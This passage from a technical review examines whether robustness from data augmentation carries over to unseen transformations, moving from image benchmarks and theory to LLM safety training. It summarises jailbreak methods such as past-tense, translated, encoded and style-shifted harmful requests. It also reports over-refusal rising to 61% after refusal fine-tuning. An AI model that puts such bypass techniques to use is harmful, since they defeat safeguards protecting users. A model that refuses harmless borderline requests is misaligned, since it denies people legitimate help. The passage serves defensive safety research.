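A model with no special robustness has an effective robustness of about zero. A model can score higher than that and still be less accurate on shifted data than an ordinary model. On a test of neighbouring video frames, models trained against adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without that training.

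One of the natural tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that some of the same researchers had helped collect by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test. Among models with extra robustness training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05.

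More varied training data was the main thing that helped across several natural shifts, but it helped only a little. In the best case, a model that used 300 million extra images reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another model trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, so a larger dataset alone was not enough.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* reached a more hopeful conclusion using different tests. Training a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix combined lowered its error from 63.9% to 53.2% on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. On Real Blurry Images, a set of naturally blurred photographs, error fell from 58.7% to 51.7%. But the same training helped little with shifts in photographs of shopfronts and clothing.

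The combination lowered error on ImageNet-C by 17.1 points in Mintun and colleagues' tests. Dividing the 10.7-point and 7.0-point improvements by that figure gives transfer ratios of about 0.6 and 0.4. These ratios are rough because the numbers come from different papers.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and mostly about which natural shifts to count. Taori and colleagues also analysed ImageNet-R and found that combining DeepAugment and AugMix gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on it. Renditions change colour and texture, as DeepAugment does, and a blurry photograph resembles an overlaid one. ImageNetV2 has no such visible change for augmentation to imitate. This pattern is expected if similarity matters for natural shifts too, although neither paper measured how similar its training pictures were to its natural tests. So synthetic training can help with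 a natural shift, but a good average score on synthetic corruptions is weak evidence that it will.

### Web-scale models on unusual distortions

Vision models trained on web collections do much better than older ones on both corruptions and renditions. This may be because training at scale teaches a general ability to recognise objects however they appear, or because it leaves fewer transformations that a model has never seen.

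ImageNet-C cannot decide between them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures, and easily found examples resembling its noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. They therefore built a benchmark from six distortions that should be rare on the web:

- mosaic, which rebuilds the picture from small tiles of other photographs
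- glitched, which shifts strips of the picture and separates its colours
- vertical lines, which redraws the picture in short coloured strokes
- geometric shapes and stickers, which cover it with shapes or with scraps of other pictures
- luminance checkerboard, which brightens and darkens alternate squares

Models had to sort the pictures into 16 categories. The best of the 58 vision models, a large EVA model, averaged 67.5%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9%. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 54.1% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, though newer models have since replaced both. The 19 human participants averaged 47.0%, and the best of them scored 55.2%. In the 2018 experiments, for most distortions, people had beaten networks trained on ordinary photographs.

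These results do not clearly show that more data produces general invariance, because the strong models were also larger and built differently. Training on web data also did not guarantee a high score. A mid-sized vision transformer (a network that reads a picture as a grid of patches) averaged 36.4% after training on web pictures from LAION, while another of the same size class averaged 47.1% after training on a larger edition of ImageNet. The second model used smaller patches and a different training recipe, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the data either.

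Li, Klein and colleagues also tested how much room was left. They took a very large vision transformer that had learned from about two billion web pictures and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 pictures with the exact distortions in the test. These are the results for four of the six, as percentages of pictures classified correctly:

| Distortion | ResNet-50, ImageNet only | Web-trained transformer | Same transformer after training on the distortions | Best human score |
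|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 45.2 | 80.6 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 51.2 | 93.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 20.8 | 69.8 | 96.8 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4 | 88.2 | 97.8 | 63.4 |

(The paper gives conflicting starting figures for stickers and geometric shapes.)

What the transformer learned from web data was useful against these distortions but far from complete. It closed about a third of the gap between ResNet-50 and the fine-tuned model on mosaics, and almost nine tenths on the checkerboard. A model with fully general invariance would have gained little from fine-tuning on these distortions, but this one gained 42 points on vertical lines, while its accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed (99.8% before and 99.2% after).

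Even the partial success may be partly due to similar pictures in the training data. To show that the new distortions are rare, Li, Klein and colleagues measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of two collections of pictures. The distance was about 70 between LAION and the new benchmark, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. But a distance between whole collections can miss a small number of close matches, as the distance between averages did in Mintun and colleagues' experiment. If one picture in 50,000 resembled a photo mosaic, LAION-400M would contain 8,000 such pictures, and they would hardly change the overall distance.

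The training method may also provide practice. Li, Klein and colleagues suggest that some models handle covered objects well because they learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. That task is quite similar to two of the six distortions, though it is not one of them.

### Removing similar pictures from the training data

To separate the two readings, researchers have to retrain a model on data they control. They have done this with CLIP, a model OpenAI introduced in 2021 that learns to match pictures with their captions. CLIP can then classify a picture by comparing it with a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a dog".

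*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) first looks at ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings. CLIP classified 69% of the sketches correctly when its training data, LAION, contained a near-duplicate, but 35% when the closest LAION picture was quite different. Similarity mattered, though the sketches with no close match may also have been harder to classify.

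For each test sketch, they then found the most similar picture in ImageNet and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training pictures and left the rest no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the remaining pictures scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. By the usual trend, an ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14%.

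Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches between training and benchmark images explain little of CLIP's advantage, and that CLIP learns more general features from the scale and diversity of its data. They also noted that if the benchmark contained a sketch of a dog, they had removed similar sketches of dogs from the training data, but sketches of cats and chairs could remain. In effect, they had tested CLIP on new content in a style that was still in its training data.

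A partly overlapping team tested the new style directly. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled thousands of pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 6.4% of the 2023 experiment's reduced training set turned out to be renditions, which is more than ten million pictures. They then assembled 57 million pictures that were almost all natural and trained new CLIP models on collections of equal size:

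| Training pictures (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on natural tests | Accuracy on rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

These scores are for versions of the tests from which the team had removed pictures of the wrong type. The strict sorting also threw out many ambiguous pictures, which could have made the natural-only collection in the first row too narrow in other ways. But the collection in the second row excludes those pictures too, and training on it still more than doubles accuracy on renditions, so the gain came from the renditions it includes.

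The team repeated the comparison between natural pictures and random web pictures with training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures. On most rendition tests, the model trained only on natural pictures was only about 0.4 times as accurate as the web-trained model, and this ratio barely changed with size. If more data alone produced general invariance, the ratio should have risen as the number of photographs grew about fourteenfold.

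This result supports the second reading more strongly than anything in LAION-C supports the first. It also explains the 2023 result, since a model that has seen millions of drawings does not need a drawing that closely matches each test picture. The first reading is still partly right. The natural-only model scored well above chance on renditions, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a model trained on more natural photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. Scale seems to reduce the number of examples a model needs to learn a new family of transformations, but the model still needs some.

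It is less certain how far this extends, because the 2024 experiment covered one broad change of style and a fairly small version of CLIP. The team left other kinds of change to later work. A similar test of LAION-C would mean finding the web pictures closest to each distortion, removing them from the training data and retraining a strong model. Running newer models on LAION-C would be less conclusive, because the benchmark's pictures have been public since 2025 and may now be in the models' training data.

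## Why would augmentation stop at the transformations it was given?

Even after training on 57 million natural photographs, CLIP needed some renditions in its training data before it handled renditions well. The quantity that augmented training minimises suggests why:

augmented loss = average over examples i and transformations t in T of ℓ(f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Here T is the collection of transformations the developer chose, usually including one that leaves the example unchanged, and ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the right response. In practice, a program applies a random transformation from T each time it shows the model an example. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* points out that training this way amounts to gradient descent on exactly this average.

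The loss depends only on the model's outputs for the inputs t(xᵢ), so two models that agree on those inputs have the same loss, however much they disagree elsewhere. If a developer trains on harmful requests in English and French, a program that declined exactly those requests, word for word, and answered everything else would have a loss of zero. So would a model that declined harmful requests in every language and encoding. Training rarely produces the word-for-word program, but the loss doesn't rule it out. A model's behaviour on a held-out transformation depends on its structure, its starting weights and the training procedure.

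### The simplest case

A linear model shows what augmentation does when nothing else helps. It multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results, so f(x) = w·x. Suppose the developer adds random shifts εu to the inputs, where u is a direction of length 1 and ε is a random amount with mean 0 and variance s². With squared loss, the average over ε for one example is:

average of (w·x + ε(w·u) − y)² = (w·x − y)² + 2(w·x − y)(w·u) × (average of ε) + (w·u)² × (average of ε²)

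The average of ε is 0 and the average of ε² is s², which leaves:

(w·x − y)² + s²(w·u)²

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is a penalty on w·u, the amount the output changes when the input moves one unit along u. Training on shifted copies is therefore the same as training on the originals with a penalty on sensitivity along u. The penalty does not apply to sensitivity along a direction v at right angles to u, so the model can be as sensitive along v as before.

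Consistency training gives the same penalty here. The outputs for the original and the shifted copy differ by ε(w·u), so their mean squared difference is again s²(w·u)².

*The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) derives the general rule for linear models with squared loss. For any random augmentation that leaves each input unchanged on average, the penalty depends on the covariance of the changes, meaning how much they vary in each direction. Independent shifts along several directions add one penalty per direction.

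Imagine a model that scores pictures for how likely they are to show a dog, using only brightness and blueness. In the training pictures, dogs happen to appear in brighter and bluer scenes, so both measurements predict the label. But changing a picture's brightness or tint doesn't change what it shows. Suppose the two measurements are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and ordinary training gives both a weight of 1. The average squared error with weights w₁ on brightness and w₂ on blueness is then (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)² plus a constant.

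Now the developer adds random changes of brightness with variance 9. Training minimises:

(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)² + 9w₁²

The solution is w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 1. The table shows how much the score changes after a one-unit move in each of four directions, written as (brightness, blueness). Overlap is the cosine of the angle between each direction and u.

| Direction of change | Overlap with u | Change in score before | Change in score after | Improvement | Transfer ratio |
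|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | – |
| Mostly brightness (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.40 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| Mostly blueness (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.40 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| Blueness (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

The transfer ratio equals the overlap because training changed only the weight along u. This is a small-scale version of the similarity effect seen in images.

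The ratio matches the overlap so neatly only because of the numbers chosen. If the original weights had been 1 and −1, the "mostly blueness" change would have moved the score by 0.2 before training and 0.74 after, because the effects of brightness and blueness had been offsetting each other before training. Correlation between the measurements can also change the result. If brightness and blueness have a correlation of 0.5 and the original weights are 1 and 1, the same training lowers the brightness weight to 0.08 but raises the blueness weight to 1.46, because blueness partly replaces the lost evidence from brightness. So training against one change can make a model more sensitive to another at right angles to it, which may partly explain why noise training lowered accuracy on fog.

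Partial overlap can also give complete protection, because accuracy and attack success rates depend only on the model's decisions, not on the scores behind them. Suppose a picture's score is 1 above the cut-off for "dog". Before training, a one-unit darkening along the "mostly blueness" direction lowers the score by 1.4 and changes the answer. After training, it lowers the score by only 0.86, so the answer stays the same. Lin and colleagues found a related effect in their linear models, where distortions from augmentation that spoil numerical predictions often do no harm when the model only has to choose between two classes.

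The linear model is a poor guide to how many examples a developer needs. If only 1% of the copies had their brightness changed, the average of ε² would be 0.09 instead of 9, and the brightness weight would fall only to 0.92. But in the image experiments, a few close examples were enough. A linear model must use its one brightness weight on every picture, whereas a deep network can learn a separate response to rare inputs. This is why the minimal sample distance depends only on the nearest training example.

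### From linear models to neural networks

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved a similar result for nonlinear models. Tikhonov regularization means adding a penalty that favours smooth functions. Bishop added small random noise with mean 0 and variance η² independently to every input number. To leading order in η², the function that minimises squared error on the noisy data also minimises the ordinary error plus:

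η² × ½ × average over inputs x of the sum of squared slopes (∂f/∂xⱼ)²

(Bishop's error function has the same factor of ½.) In a linear model, the slopes are the weights, and the penalty is the sum of the earlier penalty over a full set of perpendicular directions.

The proof assumes plenty of data, a model flexible enough to come close to the best possible answer, and noise small enough that the function is nearly linear over the range the noise covers. That last assumption limits how far the result applies to language. Translating a sentence or writing it in Morse code is a large change to the input, and a low slope at the English version doesn't guarantee a similar output for the translated or encoded one.

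The directions that matter can also be in a model's feature space rather than in the raw input. Dao, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, studied kernel classifiers, which turn an input into a list of features φ(x) and then apply a linear model to them. They assumed a smooth convex loss (one with no false minima) and transformations that change the features only a little. Augmentation is then approximately equivalent to replacing each example's features with their average over the transformed copies and penalising the variance of the output around that average. With squared loss the equivalence is exact, and a random shift along u in feature space gives the same penalty as before, s²(w·u)².

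Dao and colleagues checked the approximation on small images with rotations, crops and blurs. It followed the true loss reasonably well, even for a small deep network, though they note that the theory is not exact for deep networks. The theory still gives a reason to measure how similar transformations are inside a network, as Mintun and colleagues did. Two transformations that look nothing alike can overlap if they move the network's features in the same direction.

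*Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) extends this to a much wider range of augmentations, including ones that change the label or shift the average input. It covers any network in which training adjusts only the last layer. The penalty is again uneven and is heaviest on the feature directions that the augmentation varies most. But the paper's formula gives the squared error on new data like the original training data, so it doesn't predict the error on a held-out transformation.

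### Training on a complete group

Other theorems assume that the transformations form a group, which means that applying two in a row gives another member of the group and that each can be undone by a member, as with rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. In *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, Chen, Dobriban and Lee first assume that transforming the data leaves its distribution unchanged, so that a rotated picture is as likely to turn up as an upright one. Averaging an estimate over the group then reduces its variance without adding bias. If the distribution changes a little, averaging adds some bias, which can outweigh the reduction in variance. This account does not cover added noise, because noisy pictures cannot have exactly the same distribution as clean ones.

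These results explain why augmentation helps a model learn from limited data. Others show that augmentation over a complete group can produce true invariance:

- Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, consider networks of several purely linear layers with squared loss. Their group is finite and consists of repetitions of one step, such as a quarter turn. If training includes every member, the best solution is the same as for a network whose design makes it invariant.
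- Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, consider the average output of many networks with different random starting weights. If the networks are infinitely wide and train on every member of a finite group, the average respects the symmetry for every possible input, including inputs unlike the training data. The individual networks do not. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) shows that the effect does not depend on infinite width.

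The invariance generalizes very strongly to new content, but only for the group of transformations in the training data. An ensemble that is perfectly invariant to quarter turns has no guarantee of invariance to blur. The guarantee also requires the training data to include every transformation in the group, and a developer can't list every paraphrase of a request.

Single networks usually fall short of this ideal even on the transformations they trained on. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) found that models trained with augmentation classified transformed pictures accurately, but the raw scores behind their answers still varied considerably. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) reports that invariance to rotation learned through augmentation carried over "mildly" to unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

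Augmentation can fail even within one family of transformations if the training data leaves some cases out. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trained three common types of network on handwritten digits at eight angles, but left out the upright pose of one digit. The training data included every other digit upright, and this digit at the other seven angles. The networks were still considerably less accurate on the missing pose than on ordinary test pictures, and much longer training did not help.

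Accuracy on the missing upright pose improved when training included more angles, which put the nearest ones closer to upright. This fits Perin and Deny's theory, which treats networks as infinitely wide and predicts that they succeed if the classes are distinct enough and the poses close enough together. The networks filled in gaps between similar pictures and did not learn rotation as a rule that applies to any digit. If safety training worked the same way, a model that had learned to decline French requests about weapons might still answer French requests about fraud. But these networks started from random weights, whereas a language model already knows a lot of French when safety training starts.

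### How protection could spread further

None of these results proves that protection must stop at the trained transformations. It could still spread in at least three ways: through overlap between transformations, a shared internal representation of meaning, or a general loss of sensitivity.

The effect in the dog example is overlap, so a held-out transformation should benefit to the extent that it moves the model's features in the same directions as a trained one. Training on a broad mix makes a close match more likely, and the breadth seems to do little harm, at least for images. Mintun and colleagues found that adding a few edits similar to the held-out one lowered error much more than adding many dissimilar edits raised it.

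If a model represents different forms of a request in the same way, safety training on one form could also protect against the others, however different they look. Suppose the model computes f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns a request into a representation of its meaning and g produces the response. If h gives nearly the same result for a request in English and in Morse code, any change that safety training makes to g affects both, even if the training data contains no Morse code.

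If everything worked this way, refusals learned in English would carry over without any augmentation, but they often did not in the models Wei and colleagues tested. A model might instead base its refusals partly on meaning and partly on wording, and augmentation could then change how much it relies on each. A simple example is a linear model with one feature for harmful meaning, which is 1 for a harmful request in any form the model can read. It also has a feature for each form, which is 1 if the request contains wording typical of harmful requests in that form. All the features are 0 for harmless requests. An output of 1 means a firm refusal and 0 means no refusal.

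Gradient descent that starts from zero weights finds the smallest weights that fit the training data (smallest in their sum of squares). After training in English only, the meaning feature and the English wording feature each get a weight of ½. A harmful request in any other form then gets an output of ½. After training in English and French, the meaning feature gets ⅔ and each wording feature gets ⅓, so a request in Morse code gets ⅔. In general, after training on k forms:

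output on a held-out form = k/(k + 1)

Training on five forms instead of English alone raises the output from 0.5 to 1 on the four added forms and from 0.5 to 0.83 on a held-out form, a transfer ratio of 0.67. The meaning feature is useful in every form and each wording feature in only one, so each added form increases the benefit of putting more weight on meaning.

A pretrained language model plausibly has something like the meaning feature. The same facts and instructions appear in its training text in many languages and notations. A model with limited capacity can predict that text better if it stores each fact once and uses it in every form than if it stores a separate copy for each form. Some pages also print a translation or a decoded message beside the original, which gives the model direct practice in matching the two. An image classifier trained only on labelled photographs gets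 no comparable practice with blur or fog, so the vision results may understate what safety training can do.

This argument is about what pretraining favours, though, and doesn't show that refusals use the shared representation. Only evidence from inside language models can settle whether they do. A model that correctly answers a question in Morse code must recover the meaning somewhere, but it may do so too late in its processing to affect whether it refuses, or in a part of the network that has little influence on refusal.

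Making a model less sensitive to all changes would also protect it against unfamiliar forms, but it would then respond less to differences that matter. Adding noise in every direction, as in Bishop's proof, penalizes sensitivity in every direction. In the dog example, adding noise of variance 1 to both measurements lowers both weights from 1 to 0.5, which halves the effect of every change of brightness or tint. But if the model also had a measurement of something relevant, such as the shape of the ears, noise on that measurement would lower its weight too. Similarly, a language model that became less sensitive in general would respond less to the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

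The three mechanisms predict different results for a held-out form, assuming that the training data includes harmless requests in altered forms as well as harmful ones:

| Mechanism | Which held-out forms become safer | Effect of training on more families | Harmless requests in the held-out form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Those that resemble a trained form | Helps if a new family resembles the held-out form | Mostly still answered |
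| Shared meaning | Those the model reads well | Helps even without a resemblance | Mostly still answered |
| General loss of sensitivity | Most forms, whether or not they resemble a trained one | Helps only by lowering sensitivity further | Declined more often |

The most informative test uses a held-out form that the model reads well and that works on a different principle from anything in training. If the model starts to decline harmful requests in that form and still answers harmless ones, shared meaning is the most likely explanation. If it declines both, it has probably lost sensitivity. If nothing changes, any protection it shows on other held-out forms probably comes from overlap with the training forms. Measuring the distance between forms inside the model can't replace choosing them carefully, because a shared representation of meaning would put a French request and an encoded one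 close together.

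## Does safety training on paraphrases carry over to other rewordings?

Safety training should generalize most easily to ordinary rewordings. A model understands them about as well as the original request, so a low attack success rate is unlikely to result from the model failing to understand. Any protection that depends on the meaning the two versions share should appear with rewordings before it appears with translations or encodings.

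### How much refusals vary with wording

Zhou and colleagues prepared 370 harmful requests in five forms each: the original English, an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent the same prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all of which now have successors. Another model, Claude, judged the replies.

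On average, rewording the requests made little difference to how often the models replied unsafely. Across the five models, 12.4% of replies to the original requests were unsafe, compared with 11.1% of replies to the paraphrases. Zhou and colleagues compared each reworded form with the original on each model, making 20 comparisons in total. Only six showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of those the reworded form led to fewer unsafe replies. The exception was GPT-4o mini in Chinese, where unsafe replies rose from 7.6% to 13.5%.

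For individual requests, the wording mattered much more. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 5.4% of the requests in their original form, but to 12.4% in at least one of the five forms. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 14.9% and 27.8%. This did not show in the averages because different requests got unsafe replies in different forms.

Five tries give a model more chances to fail than one, even if the wording never changes. Zhou and colleagues therefore sent the original wording five times to two of the models, with randomness in the replies set to the minimum. The replies didn't change from safe to unsafe for any of the 370 requests. Judging errors are harder to rule out. A second judge disagreed with Claude's verdicts on about 5% of a sample of 250 replies, and each of the four extra forms adds another chance for a mistake, though a human annotator agreed closely with Claude in both Chinese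 and English.

The five forms are also less varied than they look, because the same machine-translation tools produced three of the four rewordings, including the paraphrases, which were translated into another language and back. A language model wrote the fourth, the indirect questions. In the three models for which Zhou and colleagues give figures, the indirect questions alone drew unsafe replies to a further 1.1–4.6% of requests. They were also the most likely to change the request's intent, which survived in 82% of them and in 92–94% of the other rewordings. However, counting only the rewordings that kept the intent barely changed the overall result.

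A developer who compared only the average rates for originals and paraphrases would find almost nothing to fix in these models. The models can improve by reducing the share of requests that fail in at least one form.

### Guard models trained on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained six guard models to give paraphrases the same safety score. These guards score a chatbot's reply, not the user's request, so the experiment is one step removed from refusals. A small language model paraphrased each reply and discarded versions that it judged to have a different meaning. If p₁ to pₙ are a guard's probabilities that the n versions are safe, training minimises:

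(1/n) × sum over i of |pᵢ − p̂|

The whole set shares one target, p̂, so the method needs no human labels. It is a form of consistency training, which *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies to a chatbot's own refusals.

The choice of target score, p̂, matters a great deal. Using the mean score made the guards very stable, partly by pushing scores towards "safe", but it lowered their accuracy on a separate benchmark. Pinneri and Louizos instead chose a target near the main cluster of scores, leaning slightly towards "unsafe" when the scores were evenly spread. This raised accuracy for five of the six guards.

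They then tested the guards on four styles that were absent from training: Shakespearean English, legal jargon, melodrama and pirate talk. The score is the flip rate, the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. The table averages it over replies that the guard had scored as confidently safe, confidently unsafe or in between:

| Guard model | Flip rate on ordinary paraphrases, before and after | Flip rate on new styles, before and after | Transfer ratio |
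|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 49.7% → 40.6% | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 63.1% → 42.2% | 0.64 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 35.9% → 38.5% | −0.14 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 54.9% → 41.8% | 1.00 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 45.5% → 26.0% | 1.37 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 52.3% → 30.5% | 0.76 |

The six guards' average flip rate fell by 21.2 points on ordinary paraphrases and by 13.6 points on the new styles, a transfer ratio of 0.64. This ratio is about as high as the best ones for image augmentation. But after training, the guards still flipped about as often on the new styles (36.6%) as they had on ordinary paraphrases before training (36.1%).

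After training, a change of style was less likely to reverse a guard's verdict on replies it had confidently scored as unsafe. This was true of all six models, and it made harmful replies less likely to get past the guard through rewording. Among confidently safe replies, reversals became more common in three of the six. For the larger Granite Guardian they rose from 18.9% to 26.9%, which would mean more false alarms. The figures for the unsafe group are unreliable because some seem to come from very few replies (16.67% is one in six). Training can also move replies from one group to another, so the groups before and after may not match.

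Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge that the four styles, though new to the guards, may share patterns of phrasing with the training paraphrases. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, and a guard that changes its verdict for that reason is working correctly. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs that the filtering model accepted were close in meaning, although this rose above 90% when the model kept only its most confident judgements.

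### A wider test on reward models

Developers use reward models, which score how good a reply is, to train chatbots or to pick the best of several replies. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on paraphrased replies and tested them on 28 transformations. Most of these, including typos, stray punctuation, letter-substitution codes and jailbreak templates, were quite unlike paraphrases.

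Let R(x, y) be the score for reply y to prompt x, s the score that human raters gave, and ỹ a paraphrase of y. Plain augmentation adds the pair (ỹ, s) to the training data. The consistency version instead minimises the average of:

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

Here α sets how strongly training penalises a difference between the two scores. The test measures how often the model ranks the better of two replies first, and how much this accuracy drops after a transformation.

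On ordinary chat, the consistency term cut the drop from 5.0 points to 1.4 on paraphrases and from 15.9 to 8.3 on the untrained transformations. The second reduction was 2.1 times the first (the transfer ratio), and the untrained transformations had more room to improve.

Results were worse on the safety questions, which test whether the model prefers a refusal when one is appropriate. The consistency term cut the drop in accuracy from 11.8 to 3.9 points on paraphrases and from 9.1 to 5.8 on other transformations. The reduction on other transformations was therefore 0.42 times the reduction on paraphrases, compared with 0.18 times for plain augmentation. But accuracy on the original questions also fell with the consistency term, from 84.6% to 78.9%. Average accuracy on the transformed questions fell slightly, from 75.3% to 73.1%, so the model had become more consistent but no better at recognising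 the safer reply.

Wu and colleagues suggest that this happened because their training data had no safety examples. That may be part of the reason, but the data had no coding or arithmetic examples either, and accuracy on transformed coding and arithmetic questions still rose from 65.9% to 69.1%.

### Safety examples in matching styles

Developers often fine-tune a chatbot for a particular kind of writing, such as news stories or legal documents. To test how this affects refusals, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in *When Style Breaks Safety*. They used harmless instructions that all asked for a list or all asked for a poem. Attack success generally rose, and it rose most for harmful requests in the style of the fine-tuning data.

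After fine-tuning on one way of asking for a list, the model also became more vulnerable to harmful requests that asked for a list in other words. Sharing an opening word with the fine-tuning requests, without asking for a list, had much less effect. In this case, the damage generalized across paraphrases.

Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples in the same style to the fine-tuning data. Xiao and colleagues compared it with ordinary safety examples in a mixture of styles. The table shows how attack success changed on harmful requests in the style of the fine-tuning data, compared with the model before fine-tuning. The last column divides the protection from mixed examples by the protection from matched ones:

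| Style | No safety examples (points) | Mixed styles (points) | Matched style (points) | Mixed ÷ matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 | 0.99 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 | 0.85 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 | 0.72 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 | 0.70 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 | 0.56 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 | 0.43 |

Mixed examples gave from less than half to nearly all of the protection that matched examples gave. The mixed examples probably resembled requests for lists much more than requests for Shakespearean English, because the former are common in ordinary instructions and the latter are rare. Two other models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 12B, showed a similar pattern. Their ratios of mixed to matched protection were highest for lists or legal documents, at around 0.8, and lowest for Shakespearean English, at 0.17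 and 0.18.

It would be more useful to know whether safety examples in one style protect against attacks in another. Xiao and colleagues report that SafeStyle made attacks less successful in styles unseen in training, but their score averages six styles, including the trained one. Some of the averages are also hard to reconcile with the main results. Fine-tuning on news stories without safety examples raised attack success on news-style requests by 34.2 points, which alone should add nearly 6 points to a six-style average. The reported average rose by only 1.6 points, so attack success on the other five styles would have had to fall considerably.

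SafeStyle also has a narrower aim than most safety augmentation. It prevents damage from fine-tuning on harmless text, so its success doesn't show that a similar number of examples would teach a model to refuse harmful requests in styles that were already unsafe. The large fall for Shakespearean English is the main evidence that they might.

### One change of tense

A change as small as putting a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's refusals. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that many models of the time refused harmful requests but answered them when they were reworded as questions about the past. With 20 tries per request, this rewording raised the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0% to 74%.

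They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a short refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. They kept the number of refusals fixed and mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation:

| Refusals as a share of the fine-tuning data | Attack success, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
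| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The gap was easy to close, but closing it completely made the model refuse more than a fifth of the harmless requests. These were borderline cases on the same topics as the harmful ones, so the model would probably refuse everyday requests less often. The 2% mixture contained about 19,000 ordinary conversations and the 30% mixture about 900, so the worst over-refusal came from training on too few examples of normal helpfulness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more data to improve the trade-off.

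Of the three tests, this experiment ran only the one for new content, since the fine-tuned models faced unfamiliar requests in the same tense as their training examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already put the requests into the future tense and measured 25% attack success against the original GPT-3.5 Turbo. They did not report the fine-tuned models' results on that version, which would have been a natural test of a new variant. They also measured over-refusal on the benchmark's harmless requests, not on harmless questions about history, which a model trained this way might be especially likely to decline.

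Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that refusals carry over more easily between languages than between tenses because a model represents translations of a sentence similarly but represents different tenses differently. They did not measure these representations. They also suggest that models may treat questions about the past as more benign. If so, the model recognised the topic but had learned a poor rule about when historical interest makes a request acceptable. Changing the tense of a request can also change what the person is asking for, so it is not always just a change of form.

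### A controlled comparison from robotics

A robotics experiment has three features that none of these safety experiments combines: a control that received the same amount of training, a separate set of unfamiliar rewordings, and a check that the model still responds to meaning. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. Its developers had fine-tuned it on ten tasks, each with a single fixed instruction. It completed 85.6% of attempts with those exact instructions and 47.6% with a paraphrase.

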